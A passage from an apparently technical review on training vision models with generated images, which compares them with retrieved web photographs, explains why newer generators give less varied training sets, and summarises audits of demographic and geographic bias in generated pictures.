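With 139,000 images of each kind, accuracy rose 3.8 points from generated images and 17.8 from retrieved ones. Name matching found only 139,000 usable aircraft images in LAION-2B, so the retrieved set could not grow further. A generator has no such limit, and accuracy was still rising at 500,000 generated images. But it took about 33 times as many generated images to match the gain from retrieved ones. If that ratio held, matching the full retrieved set would take nearly 5 million generated images after filtering, or about 15 million before it. At the speed Geng and colleagues report, that would take roughly 12,000 hours on a single high-end processor.

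Linear-probe scores also don't show the full difference. The model trained on 500,000 generated images scored about the same on the linear probe as the model trained on 15,000 retrieved images, but its zero-shot accuracy was 28.9%, compared with 39.5% for the other. The generated images seem to have taught the model useful features of aircraft without reliably teaching it which aircraft was which.

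Generated images did less well on the other benchmarks. On DTD, 110,000 generated images raised zero-shot accuracy from 56.3% to 59.6%, but larger sets gave lower scores. On ImageNet, Stanford Cars and Flowers102, training on generated images reduced zero-shot accuracy below that of the original CLIP model, and adding more images reduced it further. Retrieved images either improved accuracy or did not reduce it in every setting.

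Geng and colleagues also added generated aircraft images to the full set of retrieved ones, to see whether the two complemented each other. The mixture did better than generated images alone but clearly worse than retrieved images alone. This is perhaps the strongest evidence against using generated images, because it doesn't depend on how many of them it takes to make a fair comparison with one real image.

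The main finding held up under several checks. Images from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.3 were also less useful for training than retrieved images, as were images generated from captions of the retrieved photographs. Removing retrieved images that resembled the benchmarks' training photographs, on average 1.9% of the retrieved set, made little difference.

### Artifacts and wrong details

Some generated images have artifacts, such as blurred edges or malformed eyes and mouths. Others get the subject wrong. For example, an Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing and two sets of wheels at the rear, but generated A320s often had other arrangements. These images still look like airliners, which may be why they improved the model's general features more than its ability to name the class.

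To separate the effect of the generator's artifacts from that of wrong content, Geng and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to edit the retrieved photographs at different noise levels. Low levels add artifacts but leave the content intact. On FGVC-Aircraft, accuracy fell at every noise level, so artifacts alone do harm when classes differ in small details. On ImageNet, accuracy held up until the noise reached about half strength. At that level, the engines and wheels in the aircraft photographs were still correct, and training on the edited photographs gave clearly better results than training on images generated from scratch, so wrong content accounts for a good part of the gap between generated and real images.

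Filtering did not catch these errors. CLIP gave the generated images higher scores on average than the retrieved ones. It scored three obviously wrong pictures of flutes between 0.263 and 0.285, while a retrieved image needed only 0.249 to rank in the top 30% for that class.

### An earlier result with small datasets

Burg et al. (2023), in *Image Retrieval Outperforms Diffusion Models on Data Augmentation*, had already reported the same ordering in a different setting. They took a tenth of ImageNet, about 127,000 photographs, and doubled it with images from either Stable Diffusion 1.4 or LAION-5B, the larger collection that contains LAION-2B. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch reached 57.2% accuracy with no added images and 62.6% with retrieved images. With generated images, it reached 60.9% using the best prompts and 61.2% using the best method of fitting the generator to the ImageNet photographs.

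The differences were smaller than in the aircraft experiment. On the full ImageNet, retrieval led the best generative method by 79.0% to 78.8%, and on another benchmark, Caltech256, by 68.4% to 68.2%, which is within the margin of error. In those two cases the better argument for retrieval is that it takes less computing. Finding and downloading the images for the small ImageNet set took 28.5 hours on a machine without a graphics processor, while generating images for it took 867 GPU-hours.

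Retrieved images also did worse than additional ImageNet photographs. Accuracy reached 70.2% when Burg et al. doubled the dataset with more ImageNet photographs instead, so photographs found by web search differ a good deal from those in the benchmark.

### What the inequality leaves open

The case against generation rests on the experiments, because the inequality alone cannot explain their results. A retrieved dataset is also processed upstream data, since a search program made it by discarding nearly everything else. The theorem limits both the retrieved and generated sets to the information in LAION-2B, but doesn't imply that either is better. In principle, 139,000 generated pictures could summarise millions of photographs and be more useful for training than any 139,000 of the originals.

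A dataset can also contain more information than a model with limited computing power can learn from it. For example, the CLIP model in the aircraft experiment had already trained on LAION-2B, including the retrieved aircraft images, yet it gained 17.8 points from training again on a small, cleanly labelled selection of the same images.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) develop this objection into a theory in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Their standard example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero plainly learned a lot, but by the usual measures of information it learned almost nothing, because the rules of the games are short. They propose a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data, and argue that computation can increase it. If so, a generator could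 make knowledge easier to learn even though it adds no information by the usual measures. However, they stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task. The theory shows that generated data can be useful, but it isn't evidence that Stable Diffusion's pictures of aircraft are.

Images derived from photographs can be better training data than the same number of source photographs. *SynGallery* (2026) reports a test, not involving prompted generation, in which models learned to recognise paintings from 12,403 images, which were either catalogue photographs or gallery views rendered from such photographs. Models trained on the rendered views scored 73.47, and those trained on the catalogue photographs scored 67.18. The rendered views probably worked better because they show how a painting looks from different positions in a room, which a studio photograph does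 not.

The theorem also assumes that no information enters the chain from outside. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* argues that it therefore applies only to closed pipelines, not to those with verifiers or other external signals. Few image pipelines are fully closed, since Stable Diffusion's text encoder and the language model that writes the captions both learned from other data. But retrieval also draws on outside models, so outside signals favor generation over retrieval only where they correct the images, as the checking model did in VisionFoundry.

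The same limit applies when researchers fit a generator to a small dataset and then train on both the real and the generated images. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves a version of this for Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a sample can be used to estimate an unknown quantity. It shows that a synthetic sample contributes no more information than the real sample behind it. Generated images can still improve a model. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026), which studies time series rather than images, attributes the benefit to smoothing. The generator evens out chance irregularities in the small sample but adds some bias of its own. Generating more samples reduces random error, but it cannot remove this bias or the uncertainty inherited from a limited training set. The levelling-off in several of the image experiments is consistent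 with this.

*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) shows that the downstream model's performance depends on whether the generated images cover the real ones. If no kind of image is vastly more common in reality than in the generated set, the usual guarantees for learning from examples still hold. If the generator misses part of the real range entirely, a flexible enough classifier can be nearly perfect on generated images and almost always wrong on the missing part. Using 32,200 generated counterparts of ImageNet photographs, the researchers deliberately built a classifier that failed this way, with an error rate of 0.5% on the generated images and 99.25% on the real ones. In ordinary networks, the two error rates rose and fell together. But no test on generated images alone can rule out such a failure, so anyone training on them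 needs some real images for testing.

### Where retrieval is weak or impossible

Geng and colleagues name two situations in which generating images could be better than retrieving them. One is when nobody outside the developer can search the upstream data, because they are private, proprietary or too large to download. This is a serious limit on retrieval. At the time of the study, the early Stable Diffusion models were the only modern text-to-image generators with public training data, and even LAION took its collection offline for a time before releasing a cleaned version. *Your Image Generator Is Your New Private Dataset* (2025) describes a related use, in which the holder of a dataset fine-tunes a generator on it and trains on the output instead of the original images. Anyone who receives only the generator cannot retrieve those originals, so the comparison with retrieval has no practical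 use for them.

Medical images also have this problem, and suitable ones are scarce on the web. Geng and colleagues cite work by Yongchao Zhou, Hshmat Sahak and Jimmy Ba, who adapted Stable Diffusion with real medical images. A classifier trained on the adapted model's output beat one trained on medical images retrieved from LAION. But the adapted model had learned from medical images that were not from LAION, so the result is better evidence for generating images with the help of new real data than for generating them from LAION alone.

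In the other situation, the upstream data lack the required combination of things. A generator that has seen foxes and escalators may be able to draw a fox on an escalator, even if nobody has ever photographed one for a search to find. Geng and colleagues regard this as the most promising direction, though the evidence so far is thin. *Does Feasibility Matter?* (2025) tests part of the idea by fine-tuning CLIP on objects with realistic and unrealistic backgrounds, colours and textures. *Beyond Objects* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that unrealistic attributes often make very little difference to the trained classifier. This is reassuring for people who generate odd scenes, but it isn't evidence that such scenes improve training.

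Retrieval also works badly for rare subjects. *Few-Shot Recognition via Stage-Wise Retrieval-Augmented Finetuning* (2024) reports that many specialised concepts hardly appear in LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, and that a search for bird species by name also returns pictures of eggs and distribution maps. A generator trained on the same few examples may not do any better.

### Methods since 2024

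No method from 2025 or 2026 appears to have beaten the retrieval baseline in a direct comparison, perhaps mainly because researchers rarely run one.

The method in *Beyond Objects* is one of the strongest candidates. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on five real photographs per class, using captions that also described the background and pose. They then generated each class with backgrounds and poses drawn at random from the whole dataset, so that a classifier would not learn to associate an aircraft with one runway. Adding 100 generated images per class to the five real ones raised CLIP's accuracy on FGVC-Aircraft from 44.4% to 57.4%, while ten real photographs per class gave 55.7%. They compared their method with seven others, all generative. They did not test adding retrieved photographs to the same five, an obvious comparison because retrieval had its largest reported success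 on FGVC-Aircraft.

Other recent work leaves the same question open. *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) lists three competing methods, all of which generate images. In *LoFT* (2025), images generated from class-name prompts raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 66.6% to between 69% and 70%, and accuracy stayed in that range when the researchers added more. Images guided by a few real photographs raised accuracy above the 70.48% reached by training on 16 real photographs per class. This shows that a generator can make a few photographs more useful for training, but LAION-2B contains far more than a few for most ImageNet classes.

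*Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) comes closer to a fair test. In one experiment, generated images aimed at a vision-language model's known mistakes matched or outperformed a general set of real training images, but this comparison again doesn't separate the effect of generation from the effect of targeting. A second experiment used real and generated images that both addressed the model's failures on VizWiz, a collection of questions about photographs. Results were generally similar, and generated images did better on three benchmarks. The real images came from VizWiz, not the generator's upstream data, so this experiment also lacked the retrieval baseline, but it suggests that the disadvantage found with aircraft may not extend to every task. The newer generators that Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested made worse training images than Stable Diffusion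 1.5, so researchers can't count on newer generators to close the gap.

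## Whether newer generators make better training data

Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared training images from thirteen open generators released between 2022 and 2025, and found that the oldest generator produced the best images and the newest produced the worst. It would be reasonable to expect the opposite, because image generators have improved a great deal since Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in 2022. They follow prompts more closely and make fewer obvious mistakes, such as drawing an aircraft with the wrong number of engines.

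### Thirteen generators compared

In the main comparison, the prompts contained only the names of the 200 ImageNet classes. Adamkiewicz and colleagues shrank the images to 256 pixels per side and trained a ResNet-50 on each set of 100,000. They tested each classifier on real photographs and on new images from the generator that made its training set. The table leaves out three fast versions, which need only four denoising steps.

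| Training images | Released | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ImageNet photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | 2024 | 38.9% | 94.6% |
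| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 2024 | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| Sana | 2024 | 22.1% | 97.3% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The decline is uneven. Stable Diffusion 3.0 did almost nine points better than 2.1 and SDXL, and Lumina 2.0 did better than the older Flux-dev. The medium version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 beat the large one by more than ten points, although both came out in the same year, so the release date is only a rough proxy for whatever makes a generator's images worse for training. Each fast version did worse than its full counterpart, and SDXL-Turbo reached only 10.3%.

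Three other classifier architectures showed the same general trend. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, had already seen it in a smaller comparison, which they ran to choose a generator for another experiment. They trained a vision transformer on 130,000 images of 100 ImageNet classes, again generated using class names as prompts. Accuracy was 59.2% with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 55.9% with version 2.1 and 52.8% with SDXL. It fell about 6 points from 1.5 to SDXL, compared with 15 in the larger study.

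Images from newer generators were also worse training data for object detection and segmentation. In these tests, Adamkiewicz and colleagues used SAM3 to label both the real and the generated images. The detection score is average precision and the segmentation score is the mean overlap between predicted and reference regions, both on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training images | Detection | Segmentation |
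|---|---|---|
| Real ImageNet photographs | 20.2 | 75.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 11.9 | 49.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 11.0 | 40.2 |
| Flux-dev | 6.5 | 27.9 |
| Lumina 2.0 | 6.1 | 26.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 3.1 | 12.6 |

Both the detector and the segmentation model started from a network already trained on ImageNet photographs, so good general features did not make up for the poor images. However, these were the same images as in the classification test, generated from class names, so they don't show how the generators would do with prompts written for detection.

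The comparison has other limits. It includes no closed commercial generators, and the newest open generator dates from August 2025. The shared guidance scale of 2.0 may suit some generators better than others.

### Easy to recognise but poor for training

The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's output correctly labelled 97.9% of further images from Qwen-Image and 9.9% of photographs. Random guessing among 200 classes would give 0.5%. The classifier had learned to separate the generated classes, but this was easier than separating photographs. Newer generators often place the object in the centre, in front of a blurred or plain background. A classifier can tell koalas from brooms in such images without learning to recognise a koala half hidden by leaves.

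Wrong labels probably explain little of this, because a classifier trained on photographs recognised the generated images comparatively well. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is an exception to the pattern. The classifier trained on its images reached only 51.6% even on images from the same generator, so a lack of variety is unlikely to be its main problem.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 has the same fault at a higher guidance scale. Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023), in *Diversity and Diffusion*, used it to generate 1.2 million training images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes at the default scale of 7.5. A classifier trained on these images scored 98.5% on other generated images and 23.0% on photographs. They then clarified 105 ambiguous prompts ("drake" had produced pictures of the performer instead of ducks) and tried to make the images more varied. In the table below, spread is the average squared distance between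 an image's CLIP features and the centre of its class, multiplied by 100,000.

| Training images | Spread | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on images from the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance scale 7.5 | 1.23 | 26.3% | 98.8% |
| Guidance scale 2.5 | 2.05 | 43.4% | 91.0% |
| A different prompt for each image | 2.49 | 45.3% | 81.2% |
| Real ImageNet photographs | 2.98 | 80.8% | – |

As the images became more varied, they became harder to classify and more useful for training. This is better evidence for the value of variety than a comparison between generators, because the generator stayed the same. On these measures, Qwen-Image at a guidance scale of 2 behaves much as Stable Diffusion 1.5 did at 7.5.

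But variety does not explain the whole gap. The set with a different prompt for each image had more than four fifths of the spread of real photographs, yet training on it gave accuracy 35 points lower. The generator also got some classes wrong. Most of its "hammer" images showed no coherent object, and its "nail" images showed screws, nuts and bolts.

### Texture, fine detail and coverage

Adamkiewicz and colleagues looked for other faults by training classifiers on altered copies of the images. In one test, a depth-estimation model turned every picture into a map of distances, which keeps shapes but removes colour and texture. In another, they used BagNet, a classifier that works on patches of 9 by 9 pixels, so it can use texture but not overall shape. The gap between real and generated training data shrank with depth maps and grew with patches, as expected if poor textures are to blame.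 When they filtered the images, the gap was also wider with only fine detail left than with only coarse content.

The autoencoder causes some of this damage, mostly to fine detail, but it cannot explain the decline. Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder accounts for 2.5 points, about a tenth of the 27.5-point gap between that generator's images and photographs. FLUX's autoencoder accounts for 2.4 points, less than a twentieth of Flux-dev's gap. Since the newer autoencoder does no more harm than the older one, the extra loss must come from something else in the newer generators, such as the denoising network, its training data or its tuning.

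Across the generators, accuracy tended to rise with coverage and fall with density. Many of the weaker sets had high density and low coverage, meaning their images clustered around a few typical views. SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored low on both measures, which suggests that their images differ in kind from photographs. SDXL, for instance, tends to produce artwork unless the prompt specifies otherwise.

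### Fidelity against diversity

These results reflect a trade-off between fidelity (how realistic each image is) and diversity (how much of the range of real images the set covers).

Common benchmarks give developers little reason to keep generated pictures varied. GenEval checks whether a picture has the requested objects, colours and positions, and CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its prompt. Both rate pictures one at a time and average the results, so a lack of variety does not lower the score. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues used class names as prompts, generators that scored higher on these benchmarks tended to produce worse training sets.

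Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off without training any classifiers. They wrote captions of four lengths, from one word to about eight, for photographs from CC12M and generated 100,000 images at each length. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large did better than version 1.5 on visual appeal and agreement with the prompt. But its images were less varied, and their Fréchet distance from real photographs was greater at every prompt length.

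Neither study isolates the cause. Developers have fine-tuned recent generators to produce attractive images, which probably reduces diversity, but these generators also differ from older ones in size, architecture and training captions. A powerful generator can make good training data when researchers adapt it to the target dataset, as Azizi and colleagues did by fine-tuning Imagen on ImageNet.

### Why a bare class name works badly

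Developers now commonly train generators partly on detailed captions written by vision-language models. A class name is much more general than these captions. Zhang and colleagues argue that diffusion models struggle to move from specific descriptions to general ones, and their toy experiment with cats and dogs shows why.

The four clusters in that experiment are round, with a variance of 0.7 in each direction. White cats are centred on (3, 3), black cats on (3, −3), white dogs on (−3, 3) and black dogs on (−3, −3). The network learned only the four full descriptions, such as "white cat". The prompt "cat" means "white cat or black cat", so half the output should be white cats and half black cats.

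At every step, the denoising network in effect estimates a score *s*, the direction in which the probability of the noisy point *x*<sub>t</sub> rises fastest. For a general prompt that covers several equally common specific ones, *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the correct score is

$$s(x_t \mid \text{cat}) = \sum_i w_i \, s(x_t \mid c_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{p(x_t \mid c_i)}{\sum_j p(x_t \mid c_j)}$$

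The weight *w*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that a cat at this point belongs to cluster *i*. The network learns the scores during training but not the probabilities *p*, so it has no direct way to obtain the weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network may combine the scores without the weights.

For example, a nearly noise-free point at (3, 2) lies just below the centre of the white cats. Each cluster's score points towards its centre, and its size is the distance to that centre divided by the variance. This gives 1/0.7, or about 1.4 upwards, for white cats and 5/0.7, or about 7.1 downwards, for black cats. A black cat almost never occurs at this point, so the correct weights are practically 1 for white and 0 for black, and the point should move up towards the white cats. A plain average gives (1.4 − 7.1)/2, or about −2.9, which moves it down into the gap. Plain averaging pulls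 every point towards (3, 0), where real cats are about 0.3% as common as at the centre of either cluster.

The network's output showed a similar pull towards the middle. Zhang and colleagues measured it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{real}}}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{gen}}(x)}\right]$$

The divergence is large when real images are very improbable in the generated distribution. With natural logarithms, the divergence of 1.20 without guidance means that a typical real cat image is about three times as probable in the real distribution as in the generated one. At a guidance scale of 3, the divergence of 23.78 means it is about 20 billion times as probable. The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a set contains, fell from 1.43 to 1.03, compared with 1.82 for real cat images.

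Moving from general descriptions to specific ones is easier. If colour and species are independent, the score for "black dog" follows from scores that the network has learned:

$$s(x_t \mid \text{black dog}) = s(x_t) + \left[s(x_t \mid \text{black}) - s(x_t)\right] + \left[s(x_t \mid \text{dog}) - s(x_t)\right]$$

No weights are needed. A network trained only on "black", "white", "cat" and "dog" produced black dogs with a divergence of 1.51 without guidance and 0.93 at a guidance scale of 3, so guidance helped in this case.

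Real generators are more complicated. Their text encoders link words that often occur together, such as "yellow" and "banana", and ImageNet classes don't divide into neat alternatives. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the toy experiment only to motivate their tests on real generators. In those tests, more detailed prompts did bring the images closer to photographs. The theory alone doesn't explain why Stable Diffusion 1.5 works better with class names. The reason may be that it was trained on web captions, which are often short, but neither study tested this.

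### Detailed captions and prompt expansion

When Adamkiewicz and colleagues repeated their experiment with a caption of two or three sentences for each image instead of a class name, the classifiers became more accurate on real photographs. Coverage also rose, especially for generators that had done badly with class names. Qwen-Image, which came last with class names, was among those that did well with captions. Newer generators can evidently produce varied scenes, but often do so only when the prompt describes the scene.

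Captions did little to improve texture and fine detail, and a gap with real data remained. Adding more images also helped the newer generators less when each caption was used for five images instead of one. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that images from a single prompt become less varied as the prompt gets longer. A detailed prompt narrows the range of its own images, so a varied training set needs many different prompts.

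The captions have little practical use because they describe real photographs, and someone who already has 100,000 labelled photographs can train on those directly and reach 73.0%.

Prompt expansion needs no photographs because a language model supplies the details. In the cat example, the language model would estimate how often cats are black or white. Zhang and colleagues expanded each caption into 20 different captions of up to 30 words. The images became more attractive and more varied, sometimes more varied than real photographs, and coverage improved in most cases. But precision and density fell, and the images matched the original prompt less well, because the language model adds details that real photographs of the subject may not contain.

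It is less clear how much prompt expansion improves a downstream model. Marwood and colleagues added random modifiers such as "ugly", "very large" or "overexposed" to class names, which raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. Sentences that He and colleagues obtained from a language model helped on satellite images but slightly reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues had more success in VisionFoundry, where they trained a vision-language model on Qwen-Image pictures with a detailed prompt for each. That task depended on pictures showing exactly what the prompt described, which is what newer generators do best.

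### Changing the guidance

Lowering the guidance scale takes no extra work and can help a great deal, as it did in the tests by Marwood and colleagues. But images at a scale of 1 were largely incoherent and gave much lower accuracy. Adamkiewicz and colleagues had already set the scale at 2.0, so newer generators gave poor results even with this remedy.

Other methods change how guidance works during generation. Interval guidance switches it off in the early steps. Condition-annealed sampling adds noise to the prompt signal, then gradually removes it. Adaptive projected guidance adjusts the guidance strength separately in different directions. Zhang and colleagues found that all three increased variety but somewhat reduced visual appeal, precision and agreement with the prompt. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, their coverage was no better than with ordinary guidance, which suggests that much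 of the added variety lay outside the range of real photographs.

Combining adaptive projected guidance with prompt expansion gave the best overall balance. Images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still closer to real photographs than those from 3.5 Large under every guidance method and with prompt expansion, so these techniques reduce but do not remove the newer generator's disadvantage.

### Steering generation with the downstream model

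A generator can also take feedback from the classifier that will train on its images. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification*, first trained a classifier *f* on the available photographs. At each denoising step, a program then runs the classifier on an estimate of the finished picture and adjusts the direction of generation:

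$$\text{direction} = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \gamma \, \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) + \omega \, \nabla_x C(x, y, f)$$

The first two terms are ordinary guidance towards class *y*, with strength γ. The last term adds the feedback, with strength ω. *C* measures how much the classifier could learn from the picture. One choice of *C* is the entropy of the classifier's predictions, −Σ *p*<sub>k</sub> log *p*<sub>k</sub>, which is high when the classifier is uncertain. A prediction of 98% for one class and 2% for another has an entropy of about 0.10, while an even split has 0.69. The feedback therefore leads to unusual chameleons instead of typical ones. If it is too strong, the picture may no longer show a chameleon.

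Feedback worked only when the images stayed close to the real data, so the generator received a photograph of the class with each prompt. The photographs also corrected some images of the wrong subject. For example, the prompt "sorrel" alone had produced the plant, but the ImageNet class is a horse. On ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with very few photographs for many classes, the method improved on the previous best result for rare classes by more than 4%, with half as many generated images. On NICO++, a dataset with unequal groups of images, accuracy for the worst group rose by more than 5%.

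*Diffusion Curriculum* (2025) also starts from photographs, but varies how strongly the photographs guide generation as training proceeds, and concentrates on examples the model gets wrong. It raised a base model's accuracy on the rare classes of ImageNet-LT from 4.4% to 23.64%. Both methods add generated images to a real dataset, so they don't test whether generated images can replace one.

In 2025, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues introduced Deliberate Practice, which adapts feedback to training on generated images alone. A classifier trains on an initial generated set until its accuracy on real validation photographs stops rising. The generator then makes new images that the classifier is uncertain about, and training continues on the enlarged set. The cycle repeats many times because images that are difficult at one stage may be easy at another.

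This made generation much more efficient. On the full ImageNet, 640,000 images made this way gave better accuracy than 13 million generated in advance. The best run used 9.1 million images and reached 55.1%, slightly above the 54% that earlier researchers had obtained with 64 million. The same kind of network trained on 1.3 million photographs reached 82.6%. On ImageNet-R, which contains artworks and other renditions of ImageNet classes, training on generated images gave 57.2% accuracy, compared with 44.6% for photographs.

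Generating each image takes 1.82 times as long with this feedback, but the method still needs only about a fifth of the computation required to generate a surplus and keep only the difficult images. A larger drawback is that it needs a validation set, which for the full ImageNet contained 50,000 labelled photographs. Many people without training data would not have one. All these runs used Stable Diffusion 1.5 because it had produced the best training images in the preliminary comparison, so it is unknown whether feedback would help a newer generator as much.

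## Groups and places that generators under-represent

A low coverage score shows that something is missing from a set of generated images, but not which people or places. To find out, researchers audit the generator. They enter a prompt that leaves some details open, such as "a photo of the face of a nurse", and label each image by apparent gender, race, age or setting. They then compare the results with a benchmark, such as labour statistics or a set of real photographs. The audits described here examine the images before anyone trains a downstream model on them.

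### Early audits of people

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 faces for each of ten descriptions and ten occupations. They used a second trained model to infer gender and race, and compared the results for the occupations with US labour statistics. The second model classified 99% of the generated software developers as white, whereas 56% of US software developers identified as white.

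Much of the study by Bianchi and colleagues is qualitative. The faces generated for "a terrorist" had brown skin, dark hair and beards. A prompt for an Ethiopian man and his car produced a picture of poverty, but the same prompt for an American man did not. Adding "wealthy" did not reliably change such pictures. The researchers deliberately chose striking cases, so their examples are weak evidence of how often ordinary prompts produce stereotypes.

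Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, tested a wider range of prompts on an early version of Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Software and crowdworkers labelled the images using two genders, seven racial groups and four age groups. For the prompt "person", 70% of DALL-E 2's images showed men, while 66% of Stable Diffusion's showed women. At least 70% of the people in each model's images looked white. Across 43 occupations, the share of women was within 5% of US labour statistics for only eight occupations with DALL-E 2 and seven with Stable Diffusion. DALL-E 2 produced no Black workers for 72% of the occupations, and Stable Diffusion none for 37%.

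Naming a gender or race in the prompt made the images more diverse but did not always work. About 5% of DALL-E 2's images showed the opposite gender from the one requested, and "black mail carrier" produced white people. Image quality also tended to be lower when the prompt asked for the gender the generator rarely showed by default. Someone who balances a training set through prompts could therefore get equal numbers of men and women but lower-quality images of one gender.

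*Stable Bias*, a 2023 study by Luccioni and colleagues, found that generated images reflected the make-up of the US workforce but consistently under-represented marginalised groups, according to *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025). This is a milder result for occupations than the near-total skews that Bianchi and colleagues reported. The choice of occupations may explain part of the difference, since several of those they studied were already very unbalanced in reality.

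Porikli and Porikli had people label about 16,000 images on 160 topics from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a FLUX model. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, 45% of the people in images of negative actions such as fighting looked Black, compared with 16% for positive actions such as studying. Counting Black people across the whole set would not reveal this stereotyped association.

### Objects and places

*DIG In* (Hall, Ross and colleagues, 2023) compared generated pictures of everyday objects with real photographs from two collections. For GeoDE, residents of six world regions photographed objects around them, and the study used 180 photographs of each of 27 objects from each region. It also used photographs of 95 objects from Dollar Street, whose photographers made a point of visiting poor and remote places. The study tested five generators with an object's name alone, then with a region or country added.

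Hall and colleagues calculated precision and coverage separately for each region, so they compared images generated for "car in Africa" and similar prompts only with photographs from Africa. They also used CLIPScore to check whether the images showed the requested object. For each object, they took the 10th-percentile score, because the lowest-scoring images gave the clearest evidence of failure.

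When the prompt named only the object, precision and coverage were similar across regions. When it also named a region, both tended to be lower for Africa, West Asia and East Asia than for Europe and the Americas. Generated images of cars in Africa almost always showed boxy SUVs in rural or desert-like scenes, which are rare in GeoDE. DALL-E 2 depicted stoves in West Asia as round basins of burning coal. Naming a country instead of a region usually improved coverage, probably because a region name like "Africa" is so general.

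*Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance* (Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports results for one latent diffusion model on GeoDE. Africa was the worst region overall. Its precision, which reflects realism, was 0.273, compared with an average of 0.413, while its recall, which reflects variety, was 0.395, above the average of 0.337. On these measures, the African images were less realistic than average but not less varied. Recall can be misleading, though, because varied but unrealistic images can raise it, which is why Hall and colleagues used coverage instead.

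Askari Hemmat and colleagues then steered each new image away from earlier ones while keeping it close to two real photographs. This raised precision for Africa to 0.417 and recall to 0.476, so steering can reduce at least part of the gap without retraining the generator.

Both studies need suitable real photographs, but the audit in *GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does not. Each of four generators produced 250 images for every combination of ten objects and sixteen countries, 160,000 in all. The objects included houses, cars, chairs and cooking pots, and the prompts had the form "a photo of a car in Nigeria". A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated every image from 1 to 5 for affluence and for maintenance (the object's physical condition). It also answered multiple-choice questions about the object and its background, such as what a house is made of or what kind of road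 is visible.

For each question or rating, a diversity score measures how evenly the images are spread over the possible answers. If there are *K* possible answers and *H* is the entropy of their shares, the score is

$$\text{diversity} = \frac{\exp(H) - 1}{K - 1} $$

The score is 0 if every image gets the same answer and 1 if all answers are equally common. With four possible answers, an even split between two of them gives 0.33.

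Images of India, Nigeria and Colombia looked the poorest, with average scores of 2.31 for affluence and 3.34 for maintenance. Images of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom looked the richest, with average scores of 3.53 for affluence and 4.30 for maintenance. About 77% of the Nigerian car images showed a dirt or gravel road, while 85% of the American ones showed a paved road. In images made by Stable Diffusion 3.5, 99% of Egyptian houses were stone and 88% of British houses were brick.

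However, images of richer countries were not more varied. India had the lowest overall diversity score, at 0.34, followed by Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, at 0.36 to 0.37. Egypt had the highest, at 0.41. Generators therefore portray many countries narrowly, and they also show some of them as poor and run-down.

Real photographs from GeoDE were more varied on the same measures:

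| Diversity score | GeoDE photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the object | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Background | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Maintenance | 0.61 | 0.34 |

The generators also placed many household objects outdoors. About 96% of the cooking pots in GeoDE are indoors, compared with fewer than 1% of those generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1. The wording of the prompts may partly explain this. Hall and colleagues point out that people tend to mention a location only when it is worth mentioning, and that captions with place names may often come from travel websites or stock photographs. Adding "in Nigeria" to a prompt could therefore produce the kind of picture taken for tourists instead of a cooking pot in somebody's kitchen.

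Gemini's labels are reasonably good. Its answers about objects and backgrounds matched those of human annotators 86% of the time. The rank correlation between its ratings and those of local people was 0.76 for affluence and 0.69 for maintenance. But no raters from Nigeria or Turkey were available, so no local people checked the low ratings for Nigeria.

### Where the captioned photographs come from

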